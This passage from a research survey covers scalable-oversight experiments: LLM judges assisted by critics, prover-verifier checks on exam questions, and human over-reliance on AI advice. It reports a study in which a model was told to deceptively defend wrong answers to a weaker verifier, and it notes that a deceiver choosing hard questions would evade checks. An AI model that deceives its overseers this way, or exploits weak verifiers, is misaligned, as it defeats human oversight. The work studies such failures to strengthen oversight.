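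Every judge did better than simply accepting the solutions. The most striking case is Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself but correctly judged at least 91% of the solutions. These tasks suit a judge well because the judge can test a proposed rule on the examples or work through a program step by step.

In the last two rows, the judges did about as well without a critic, and the small gains could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues examined the transcripts to find out why. After a debate, the first three judges had done their own checking in at least 91% of the cases they got right. The judge from the gpt-oss family had done so in only 31%, compared with 82% after consultancy. It had begun to summarise the critic's opinion as testimony instead of testing it. In those two pairs, the critic was also hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from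 wrong ones, so it could give the judge little help.

The successful judges may not have verified much either. Their scores came within three points of the critic's, as they would if they had just copied its verdicts. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues say the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", even though it was instructed to check. If so, much of the gain came from deferring to a better-informed source, and it would disappear whenever the critic shared the solver's mistake.

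In these tests, the judges did just as well with only the solution and the critic's first statement as they did with further argument between solver and critic. One commenter on the blog post objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't really debating, and that the set-up tests "a scaffolded grader". That description is fair, and the experiments provide little evidence about what would happen if the critic were trained to win.

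### Sincere mistakes and instructed lies

In Zhang and colleagues' simulations on exam questions, the verifying model challenged the weakest part of the prover's argument. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table compares all of the prover's first answers with those the verifier later accepted unchanged. The last column shows how acceptance changed the odds that an answer was right.

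| Prover and verifier | Questions | Right at first | Right if accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 76% | 94% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 98% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 97% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 19% | 15% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 59% | 2.0 |

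For the first two pairs, passing the check was strong evidence that an answer was right. But Haiku failed to accept a third of Sonnet's right answers, and GPT-5.4-mini failed to accept nearly half of GPT-5.4's. An overseer who treated every unaccepted answer as wrong would judge about 71% of Sonnet's answers correctly, fewer than if she accepted them all. The check is useful to an overseer who can send the doubtful answers to an expert.

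The same Claude pair failed on the harder questions. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong answers and only 25% of its right ones, so its approval was, if anything, weak evidence that an answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a verifier without the knowledge to test a difficult claim may challenge only the parts it half understands. A check that works on one set of questions can therefore be useless on a harder set, even with the same two models.

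Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the right answers to GPQA Diamond and told it to defend a wrong one each time. Haiku accepted 6% of these false answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9%, but this difference could easily be chance. Haiku accepted 15% of the wrong answers that Sonnet had given sincerely on the same test. Sincere mistakes were harder to catch than deliberate lies, probably for the reason Kenton and colleagues give, since Sonnet made its mistakes on hard questions but lied on easy ones too. A model that chose when to lie would presumably pick the hard questions as well.

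### Over-reliance

Studies of people working with AI on other tasks suggest that Recchia's participants weren't unusual. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in making decisions and gains in creating content. Adding people usually made the result worse when the AI was better than they were, while adding the AI improved it when the people were better. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

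Explanations from an AI don't reliably help people judge its answers. Bowman and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which simple explanations made people trust an AI too much, which made the teams perform worse. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking study in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. They also cite evidence that cognitive forcing, or making people think before they can accept an AI's advice, reduces over-reliance more than explanations do.

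The timing of the AI's answer also matters. Bansal's teams did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem, and some of Bowman's participants noticed that asking for facts first kept them from being "primed into believing false answers". The manager would benefit from reading the liability clauses and writing down what she thinks they mean before she opens the review.

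Hearing only one side may worsen judges' over-reliance on AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which they heard only one side. Among people with mainstream views who started with a wrong judgment and kept it, confidence rose by 20% after consultancy and by 9.9% after debate.

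### What results from older models can show

The AI in Bowman's experiment was right on about two-thirds of the questions at best, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are also far behind current models. Some of the results depended on those weaknesses. If people know 43% of the answers and leave the rest to a model that is right 95% of the time, they score 97%, only two points more than the model alone. If they are wrong about a tenth of the answers they think they know, they score 93% and would do better to accept all of the model's answers.

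Drawing out contradictions will probably also become less effective. It corrected one in five of GPT-3.5's mistakes, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it would fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose false beliefs are consistent with one another. Checking quotations against the story doesn't have this problem, because a stronger model may choose its quotations more cleverly but can't change what the story says.

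Newer models can also improve oversight, since the overseer may be one of them. In Elasky's experiments, the judges that gained most from a critic were among the more capable ones. GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro also succeeded on the exam where Sonnet and Haiku failed, but the two pairs of models differ in many ways besides ability, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The results about human judges should last longer, because people will keep treating a failure to find objections as proof, but there are too few of these results. Recchia and colleagues (2026) knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a frontier model. The gains in the 2026 experiments with code, puzzles and exam questions all came from language models acting as judges.
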